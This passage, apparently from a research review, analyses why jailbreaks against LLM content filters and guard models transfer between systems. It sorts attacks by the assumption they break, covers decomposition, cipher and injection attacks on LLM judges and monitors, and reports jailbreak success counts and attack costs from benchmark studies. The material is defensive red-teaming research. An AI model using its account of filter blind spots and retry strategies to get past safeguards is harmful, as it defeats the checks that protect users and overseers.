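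On the larger leaderboard, agreement between two models rose by about 7 percentage points if they had the same developer and by about 8 if they had the same architecture. Both effects are small next to the 30-point gap between actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance, so a common origin explains only part of that gap. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

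Outsiders may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement connecting the two. A company that bought filters built on these models could believe it had two independent checks when it had little more than one.

Agreement on wrong answers cannot measure the overlap between filters, however. A filter has only one wrong answer for each text, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that, for simple yes-or-no verdicts, reduces to

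k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two filters would give the same verdict if each kept its accuracy but their mistakes were unrelated. In the earlier invented example, filters A and B correctly blocked 60 and 70 of 100 attacks, and they agreed on 78. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 54, so k is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.52. A k of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than chance predicts, and a k of 1 would mean their verdicts were identical. Goel and colleagues used the full version of this measure, which also includes the models' probabilities, and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

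*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found a large overlap in forecasting errors. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research.

These studies tested general knowledge and judgment, not guard models, and fine-tuning could make one filter's mistakes more or less like another's. To separate the effects of training data and base model, a researcher could fine-tune each of two base models separately on two sets of labelled examples, then try the same text attacks on all four filters. The data would be the more important cause if attacks transferred mainly between filters trained on the same examples, and the base model would be if they transferred mainly between filters that shared one.

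### Limited understanding and unclear lines

A filter may also miss an attack because it is smaller and less capable than the model it guards. If interpreting a request takes some reasoning, a large model may succeed while every small filter classifies the request as harmless. These filters would share this weakness even with different training data and base models. There are proofs that, under certain assumptions, a filter with far less computing power than its model must sometimes fail in this way.

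On this explanation, attacks should transfer more reliably from strong filters to weak ones than from weak to strong, because a request too difficult for a strong filter should also be too difficult for a weak one. Similarly, Charles and colleagues proved that attacks on certain small neural networks transfer to linear classifiers, but not necessarily the reverse.

The explanation also affects how far results from chat models apply to filters. The later version of the model-similarity study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than those written in ciphers. It suggests that prompts in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. But a cipher attack fails against a chat model that cannot read the cipher, because the model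 gives no harmful answer, whereas a filter that cannot read it may let it through. The ranking could therefore differ, or even reverse, for weak filters in front of strong models.

A more capable filter does not always catch more attacks. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more short attacks than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Better filters should make fewer mistakes, but given the trend that Goel and colleagues found, the mistakes that remain may overlap more.

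Finally, some shared mistakes may come from the task itself. Filters that see only the text can't verify whether a request to test a company's network is authorized. If they all allow such requests, they will all miss the same malicious ones. In other cases the facts are clear but people disagree about whether the text is harmful, so an apparent shared mistake may only be a disagreement with whoever labelled the test. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the differences between 20 models' ratings of job applicants and human ratings were strongly correlated across models, but noted that such ratings are subjective.

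Researchers could estimate how much unclear policies contribute to filters' shared mistakes by having several people label each test request independently. If the mistakes were mostly on requests the labellers disagreed about, clearer policies would reduce them more than a second filter would. If they were on requests every labeller called harmful, the cause would have to be the filters or the information they receive.

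## The main kinds of strategy

Strategies for getting past content filters are usefully sorted by the assumption each one violates. A strategy should transfer to other filters that rely on the same assumption, whoever built them, and fail on filters that don't. Most published attacks violate one of five assumptions.

| Class | Assumption | Filters that make it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The filter and the model read the same text alike | Filters that read the text separately from the model |
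| Scope | The harm is visible in the part the filter sees | Filters limited to one request, reply, conversation or account |
| Context | Harm can be judged without knowing the purpose or setting | Filters that receive only text |
| Independence | The text cannot sway a language model that judges it | Guard models and other language models acting as filters |
| Secrecy | A block tells the attacker nothing useful | Filters whose blocks the user can notice |

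A guard model that checks one request at a time makes all five assumptions.

### Form

A text filter processes the user's text separately from the model it guards. If the model can understand a disguised request and the filter can't, the filter lets it through and the model answers it. Keyword lists are the most vulnerable because they match exact characters, but small classifiers and guard models have the same problem. A probe is less vulnerable because it uses the guarded model's internal representation of the text, but it may still miss harm in a form that its training examples didn't include.

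Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and a general-purpose model in two configurations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in both original and altered form. They found that the guard models could not understand enciphered requests, although many general-purpose models can. They attribute this to the training data, since most guard models learned from datasets derived from a single collection, which probably contained no ciphers. If so, the same attack works on different guard models because they share training data, and training them on enciphered requests might fix the weakness. If the cause is instead that small models can't decode such text, only a more capable filter would help.

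IBM's Granite Guardian models caught nearly all the misspelled harmful requests, but they also flagged many harmless requests with the same misspellings. They had probably learned to treat odd-looking text as unsafe, so an attack may fail on such a filter even if the filter understands the request no better than others do.

Ordinary rewording seems to matter less. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested how filters for AI agents respond to typos, several writing styles and human paraphrases. All but two specialised filters changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in a control. Every filter that changed its verdicts at all did so more often when the request was in another language. Bassani and Sanchez got a different result for typos, perhaps because they misspelled the most important words or tested older filters.

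An attack on Form should transfer to any filter that is worse at decoding disguised text than the model it protects. An operator can narrow this gap by converting text to a standard form before filtering, training the filter on disguised examples, or adding a probe. Blocking everything the filter can't decode is simpler, but it also blocks harmless users who write unusually.

### Scope

Every filter examines only part of what happens. Wang and colleagues sort filters by whether they examine single tokens, whole requests and replies, or whole conversations. Harm spread over a larger unit than the filter examines may not be visible in any one part.

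Scope attacks are the easiest to predict because they depend on what a filter receives and hardly at all on how its developer trained it. Two filters that examine one message at a time will share the weakness even if their base models and training data differ. A filter built on a weaker model may catch the attack if it receives the whole conversation.

The hardest attacks to filter split a task into questions that are individually harmless. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak models can't answer. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when asked directly, but it answered 48% of the smaller questions that made them up. In another language model's internal representations, most of the smaller questions were close to harmless biology questions, while jailbreak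 prompts were close to the questions that models refuse. Even a filter that classified each message perfectly would therefore have little basis for blocking the smaller questions.

An operator can widen what a filter examines from a single request to the request and its response, then to the whole conversation, the account and finally all accounts. This takes more computation, and the later steps also require the operator to keep and compare users' records.

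Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that even a company that can see every account can't always tell whether one person is behind several of them. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers somewhere else. If the company's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records will make the same decisions in both, however much computing power it uses. To tell the cases apart, the company needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as reliable proof of identity.

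### Context

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code. The text of such a request, like that of a request to test a company's network, doesn't show who is asking or why. The user can state a purpose, but the filter can't check it. Giving weight to the statement may let a harmful request through if the statement is false, while ignoring it blocks people with good reasons to ask.

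Filters for AI agents often receive only the action that the agent proposes, without a description of the situation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) treats three such designs as typical: a list of banned patterns, a guard model, and a language model with a fixed written policy. For comparison, the study includes a language model that also receives a description of the situation. The situation can determine whether deleting a file, for example, is routine maintenance or sabotage.

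A Context attack should carry over to every filter that lacks the relevant facts, including very capable ones. Policy limits the attack, because a false purpose will make no difference to a filter that blocks all detailed instructions in some area, whatever model the filter is built on. Exact texts may carry over less well than the strategy. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave chat models matched prompts that kept the task the same but changed the apparent intent. Some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the matched prompts, or changed their behavior after a minor paraphrase.

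One remedy is to ask what a reply would enable instead of why the user wants it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 in this way. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the training reward was

reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe reply therefore received no reward, however helpful it was. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the method made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. The method changes the model, but a filter on replies can apply the same test.

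Judging the reply doesn't help when the same detailed answer is right for one user and dangerous for another. The company then has to either withhold the detail from everyone or find out who is asking. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI reviews applicants' identity and intended use before giving them wider access.

Some requests are harmful whatever purpose the user states. For half of their test, Timm and colleagues wrote 180 requests whose technical content was itself harmful, and left out any that a different stated purpose could make innocent. Outside experts reviewed the requests but partly disagreed about some in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

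### Independence

A guard model receives its instructions and the text it judges as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat part of the text as an instruction. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with any system in which the input can influence how it is processed. Keyword lists don't have this problem. Small classifiers and probes have no instructions to override, although unusual text can still change their scores.

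Language models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness, and researchers have studied them more. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports a test of 15 attack methods on 12 such judges, which found them vulnerable across many kinds of task. Changing only the prompt template, the fixed wording around the text to be judged, shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. These results suggest that the strategy will work on many filters built on language models, but that a text that works with one template may fail on the same model with another. However, many of these judges were grading translations or mathematics, and fine-tuning a model as a filter could make it harder to sway.

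A wrong verdict also doesn't prove that the text swayed the filter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that safety judges fail on unfamiliar kinds of text as well as on deliberate manipulation. A researcher could separate these two causes by comparing each attack with an equally unusual text that contains nothing addressed to the filter.

Operators can use a filter that doesn't follow instructions, or add a second check that looks only for attempts at manipulation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a separate check by a language model balanced robustness and usefulness better than the alternatives, though it requires one more model call for each reply. Because the second check is also a language model, it may also be open to manipulation, but the attacker now has to sway both it and the filter.

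Fixing another weakness can introduce this one. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that addresses Scope by comparing activity across accounts. It uses a language model to judge groups of suspicious conversations, and some of the researchers played attackers who tried to influence that model through the conversations. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about filters that explain their verdicts, because attackers can also target the reasoning.

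### Secrecy

Users can usually tell when a filter has blocked them, and can try again. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, someone who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), even without learning from the failures. An adaptive attacker learns from them and needs fewer attempts.

Sun and colleagues first considered an attacker who fixes every request in advance and never retries. A company can defend well against this attacker if harmless users who want the same information return through accounts it recognizes, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out. If harmless users also arrive through new accounts, the company can't block more attacks without also blocking more harmless users.

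Attackers can also keep retrying. Sun and colleagues proved that if a company can block only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, an attacker's chance of success approaches 100% with more retries. The attacker sees which requests get through, but the company never finds out whether it was right to block a request. In their experiments, an attacker who learned from blocks completed 99.4% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a single approach. Both results depend on the company being unable to link the attacker's accounts.

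The search procedure should work on any filter whose verdicts the attacker can see, even if the texts it finds for one filter fail against others. Hiding the verdicts completely is impractical, because honest users need to know why they got no answer. The operator can instead make repeated attempts harder by limiting retries, charging for new accounts or requiring identification. Retrying also leaves evidence that a monitor can use. Six people who spent two months attacking the monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 tended to reuse variants of the same attack under different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as this related activity accumulated.

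### How published taxonomies fit

Researchers generally classify attacks by what the attacker does to the text. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes that got past an earlier version of Anthropic's filters. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its reply.

Bassani and Sanchez distinguish adversarial attacks, which add material meant to deceive the filter, from mutations, which alter a request without adding such material. Timm and colleagues sort their 67 techniques by their role in an attack. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, 21 augmentations support it, 17 transformations change its form, and 6 follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

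| Published class | Source | Assumption it mainly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Cunningham and colleagues | Form or Scope |
| Output obfuscation | Cunningham and colleagues | Form or Scope |
| Mutations: misspellings, disguised keywords, ciphers | Bassani and Sanchez | Form |
| Mutations: veiled expressions | Bassani and Sanchez | Form or Context |
| Adversarial attacks | Bassani and Sanchez | Independence, sometimes Context |
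| Core strategies | Timm and colleagues | Mostly Context, sometimes Scope |
| Augmentations | Timm and colleagues | Mostly Context |
| Transformations | Timm and colleagues | Form |
| Follow-ups | Timm and colleagues | Scope |

Timm and colleagues' techniques match only loosely because they attack whole systems. Some augmentations work on the model's refusal training and may do nothing to a filter. The table omits secrecy because these taxonomies describe what is in an attack, not how someone found it.

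When an attack seems to fit two classes, the best test is what would stop it. If a better filter could catch the attack from the same text, the attack breaks Form. If the filter would need more of the exchange, the attack breaks Scope, and if the filter would need facts that appear nowhere in the text, the attack breaks Context.

By this test, a reconstruction attack within a single request breaks Form, because the filter has all the pieces but fails to put them together. If the pieces arrive in separate messages and the filter sees only one at a time, the attack breaks Scope. Showing the filter more of the conversation can help in both cases, since Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to reply. Output obfuscation also breaks Form in some cases and Scope in others, because a capable filter can decode some disguised replies on their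 own but needs the request to make sense of others.

Veiled expressions, such as euphemisms and metaphors, break Form if a well-informed reader would recognize the meaning, or Context if the wording is truly ambiguous.

Harmless documents next to a request are harder to classify. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that in systems that add retrieved documents to a user's question, ordinary Wikipedia text pushed filters' verdicts toward "safe". This reduced false alarms but hid some harmful questions. Independence seems the better fit because the documents don't change what the user is asking for, even though nobody wrote them to influence a filter. But the filter could be using the documents as evidence about the setting, which would make this a Context problem.

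Machine-generated strings that change a filter's verdict but mean nothing to a person fit this scheme least well. The closest category is Independence, but these strings depend more on the details of one filter's internals than on a general tendency to follow instructions, so they should transfer less reliably to other filters.

### Composites

Most real systems have several layers, so attackers combine techniques. Timm and colleagues call such a combination a composite, or a variant once every detail is fixed. A variant is more specific than a strategy, but more general than an instance because it can be used with many different requests.

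The parts of a composite attack often target different layers of defense. In the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe, reconstruction hid the request from one filter, and output obfuscation could hide the reply from another. A composite attack transfers to a new target only if every part needed there still works. An operator can therefore stop it by making one of those parts fail, unless the attacker can replace that part.

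When an attack combines several techniques, it is hard to tell which one failed if the attack fails, or whether all of them contributed if it succeeds. Timm and colleagues estimated each technique's contribution by comparing the success of random combinations with and without it. Some techniques had little effect or made attacks less successful.

Applying several transformations in a row tended to produce text that the model couldn't understand either, so Timm and colleagues allowed only one in each variant.

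### The price of disguise

Even when a model can read a disguise, handling it may take effort that the model would otherwise spend on the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured the resulting loss of capability with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that combined a fragmented request with a disguised reply, and to 49% under another.

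The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and 49% under the other. This difference matters as much as the size of the drop, because an attacker can choose the method that reduces accuracy least. Since two similar attacks differ this much, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy even less. Developers could treat the loss as a kind of protection if every disguise reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

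Earlier work had found an even wider range. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted questions with known answers, which are hard to find for truly dangerous subjects. They therefore made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked whether the answers were right. Their measure counts only the questions that the model answered:

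capability loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Across eight jailbreaks, the loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks that overcame refusals about equally often. In one version of the test, the researchers reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs so that the model's own safety training would apply. To make sure that odd wording wasn't causing the errors, they also swapped the bombs for things like unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could still solve after the swap.

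More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which the larger models could decode and Haiku often couldn't. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or added instructions reduced accuracy by less than 10% in every model more capable than Haiku. Attacks on Form therefore seem to reduce accuracy the most, but the loss is shrinking as models improve.

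This trend is bad for small filters, because a stronger model can read more kinds of disguised text without losing accuracy, while a filter that stays the same size may not be able to read them at all. Zhu and colleagues found that one automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and that its more evasive versions reduced it no more than the others. They advise developers not to rely on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

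The loss may remain larger on difficult work. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced normal accuracy by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and by 12% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. An attacker who needs a long piece of work may therefore still get much worse results from a jailbreak that barely affects answers to factual questions.

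## How far strategies carry in tests

Researchers have tried the same attacks on many filters in two settings. Some test downloadable guard models, which shows what each filter does alone. Others test commercial systems, where a filter is one of several layers and outsiders usually see only the final reply.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a plausible professional setting, so they mainly attack Context. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

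These two figures are not quite comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, and would seem to have collapsed. Working back from Young's totals gives a rough detection rate for the harmful prompts alone. (The ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.)

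| Guard model | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three guard models that did best on public prompts caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, although its overall accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. A company using public benchmarks to choose between Qwen3Guard and the older Granite Guardian would easily pick Qwen3Guard, but might then catch fewer new attacks than with Granite Guardian.

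Young suspects that some developers trained their guard models on the public prompts or close copies, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts may be harder, since Young chose kinds of attack that seemed likely to work. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which a filter could reasonably allow.

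The guard models often failed on the same prompts. At least seven of the ten models got each of 291 prompts wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect only about 140 such prompts, given each model's miss rate on harmful prompts.

Far fewer models shared another kind of failure. Two guard models answered harmful prompts instead of labeling them, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Young attributes this to fine-tuning that had not fully replaced the chat behavior of the underlying models. This breaks Independence, but it seems to depend on how a developer trained a particular guard model.

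### Shared failure or transfer?

Young's study measured shared failure rather than transfer, because it included no prompt that was developed against one guard model and then tried on another. Two filters can fail on the same prompt because they share a blind spot or because the prompt is difficult for any filter. A mixture of easy and difficult prompts makes filters' mistakes coincide even when they share no blind spot.

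A researcher could separate the two by checking whether the new harmful prompts that got past one filter were more likely than the other new ones to get past a second filter.

A new prompt of this kind has a good chance of getting past any of the ten guard models, whether they share blind spots or generalize poorly in unrelated ways. An attacker may not care which is true. It matters more to a company that wants to add a second filter, which will help much more if its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first.

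### The same attack in new words

Bassani and Sanchez came closer to testing whether a strategy transfers. They reworded a published attack that comes in several versions but kept its logic. Six of the 15 filters they tested had seemed almost immune to the original, which raised their miss rates by at most 5 percentage points. After the rewording, an attacker who could choose the best version for each request would have got between 29% and 98% of harmful requests past these six. The rewording raised the miss rates of 14 of the 15 filters.

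Tests with harmless requests help explain the earlier immunity. Three of the six filters flagged at least 92% of harmless requests placed in each version of the original attack, so they had probably learned to recognize its wording. But two others flagged none, so they can't have been reacting to the wording alone.

A test that uses only published texts can therefore understate how far a strategy carries. A published text that fails on average may also still succeed for an attacker who has a large collection to choose from. Bassani and Sanchez combined each of 84 published jailbreak texts with each of 100 harmful requests. Depending on the filter, between 0% and 55% of the combinations got through, but for nine of the 15 filters, every request got through with at least one of the texts.

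The remaining six filters missed at most 8% of the harmful requests, even when the attacker could pick the most effective text. They also flagged 22% to 89% of harmless requests placed in the same texts, compared with 2% to 39% for the other nine. Some of the texts may be objectionable in themselves, so not all of these flags are clearly wrong. Still, part of the six filters' apparent robustness may come from blocking anything that resembles a known jailbreak.

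Bassani and Sanchez also ran an automated search separately against each of the 15 filters, and it got at least 81% of the harmful requests past each one. This shows that the search procedure works on all 15, but not that any text it found for one filter would work on another.

### One filter against many kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues examined how many kinds of attack a single filter can stop. They tested 13 defensive set-ups, which protected two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, against nine attacks. People wrote some of the attacks, programs generated others, and two of the nine spread the request over several messages.

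No set-up did well against everything, and some of the gaps were easy to predict from what a filter looks for. One filter that checks for odd-looking text blocked a single attack out of the nine, which used machine-generated strings, and let every attempt with the other eight through. A guard model that missed 3% of jailbreaks written by people missed 80% of harmful requests in Bengali. (Llama 3 refused most of those, so only 4% obtained a harmful answer.)

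The hardest attack to stop was one that revises its approach over a conversation. It succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 with no filter, and more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 set-ups. Three of these read the model's reply together with the request, but the attack still succeeded against them at least 95% of the time. The most effective set-up, which examines the guarded model's internal calculations, reduced the rate to 64% on Llama 3 but only to 93% on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues think it did worse on Vicuna because that model's safety training is weaker.

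The attack writes new messages for each target, so this is again evidence about a procedure rather than any fixed message. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the defenses also had so little effect that similar success rates can't show a shared weakness.

Wang and colleagues also tried 203 prompt injections, texts written to override a model's instructions, on five set-ups that use a language model to check requests. Unlike two of Young's guard models, all five kept performing their task, but they let through 51% to 91% of the injections. Their ability to stop jailbreaks thus gave only modest protection against a related attack, although a content filter isn't necessarily meant to block an injection that asks for nothing harmful.

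### FAR.AI's test of commercial systems

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the test cited in earlier sections. Timm and colleagues sent the same attacks to leading models from four companies through the companies' APIs. They tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and older models from the other three companies two weeks earlier.

Half of the test's 360 requests were the technical ones described earlier, and the other half stated a harmful aim openly. Timm and colleagues first sent each request ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 requests at least once, and each of the other three models did so for at most one. The later successes therefore came almost entirely from the jailbreaks.

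Timm and colleagues built 1,500 static attacks from their 67 techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally, so the red-teamer couldn't favor one. The red-teamer chose what to combine with each strategy but didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

Running every attack on every request for four models would have taken more than two million prompts. Timm and colleagues instead discarded weak attacks early, separately for each model and domain.

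| Stage | Requests in each domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, to count as universal |

The early stages probably discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

The automated graders, which missed 23.6% of real successes in the hand-checked sample, probably caused more undercounting. If they missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% and count as universal. In biology they missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67% and fall short. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the test found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Still, the published counts are most likely to be too low in biology.

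This error shouldn't much affect the comparison between Google's and xAI's models, because the graders missed 24.7% of real successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. Staff couldn't measure the error for the most robust models, because they found no real successes in the 200 replies they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### What the attacks achieved

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
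|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert choice raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with or without expert choice.

Many attacks work on two companies' systems. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, although perhaps in different domains. This overlap doesn't show that the two systems share a weakness, because about 178 attacks would have been universal on both if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. The true number could be anywhere from 116 to 231, so between 50% and 100% of the attacks that were universal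 on Gemini were also universal on Grok, compared with 77% of all 500 attacks.

None of the 385 attacks that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. How far attacks in this collection transferred depended mostly on how well the target was defended.

Random search and expert choice succeeded in much the same places. Timm and colleagues took the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, and ranked them by average success rate under each method. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

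ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

n is the number of combinations, and d is the difference between a combination's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The result was 0.93, which for ten combinations means the squared differences add up to about 12, out of a maximum of 330.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new ones. If so, testers could use a low-effort random search to learn where to look. But both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so some agreement was likely. An attacker using a technique outside that collection might find other weaknesses.

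Some techniques raised the success rate for both weaker models in every domain, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain. A technique that helps everywhere probably exploits an assumption built into many defenses, while one with mixed effects may depend on details of a particular model or subject. The public report withholds details of the successful techniques, so outsiders can't check which assumptions the broadly effective ones exploit.

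Most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain. Many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

### How much the filters contributed

Timm and colleagues attacked complete systems, so an attack could have failed because of a filter, a refusal or both. But they also measured how often each company's interface blocked the plain requests before the model began to reply, which mostly indicates filters on requests.

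Fable 5's interface blocked all requests. In biology, the other three systems blocked between 82% and 99%, and random search found no universal jailbreaks for any model. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked few or no requests, except in one domain where Grok blocked 39%. Both models had universal jailbreaks in all four. This suggests that request filters stopped many of the attacks in biology, but the evidence comes from only one domain, where the graders also missed the most successes.

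In three of the five domains, GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked at most about 11% of plain requests, yet neither search found a universal jailbreak. Possible explanations are the model's refusal training, a filter on replies, or a request filter that reacts to the jailbreak but not to the plain request.

The large counts are therefore weaker evidence about transfer between filters than they seem. An attack that worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have met little or no filtering of requests at either company. Only the companies can settle this, by testing the same attacks with their filters on and off.

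### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI also expressed robustness in dollars, most simply by dividing what it spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Random search cost $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for cyber requests to Grok. It also describes a $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the full results include no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

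An average of this kind can mislead, because an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and has to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The imagined attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. To confirm a remaining candidate, the attacker tests it on 103 requests in total. This gives an 80% chance of recognizing a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

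The estimated effort for an attacker is also higher when the successful attacks closely resemble each other, because ten variations on one idea give the attacker fewer separate chances than ten unrelated ideas.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in each domain except biology, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Without the quick first check, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The price for cyber requests to Grok is $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok remained the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

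All of these figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They don't include the cost of building the tools or the risk of losing an account.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200. The same lower limit applies to Grok and Gemini in biology. This limit reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, so it doesn't show which of these defenses is strongest.

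### What no successes in 1,000 means

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts limits how common universal jailbreaks can be. If a share p of all the possible attacks were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 attacks and finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of the attacks are universal. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

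A limit of 0.3% could still allow many successful attacks, since 0.3% of more than 100 million possible attacks is at least 300,000. If the true share were 0.1%, a search of 1,000 attacks would find nothing 37% of the time. At that share, an attacker who tried 10,000 would almost certainly find one that works, unless the company closed the account first.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn at random from this collection, and only to successes that the graders would recognize. The expert's 500 attacks can't be added to the calculation because a person chose them. They are separate and arguably better evidence, because the expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini but still produced none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

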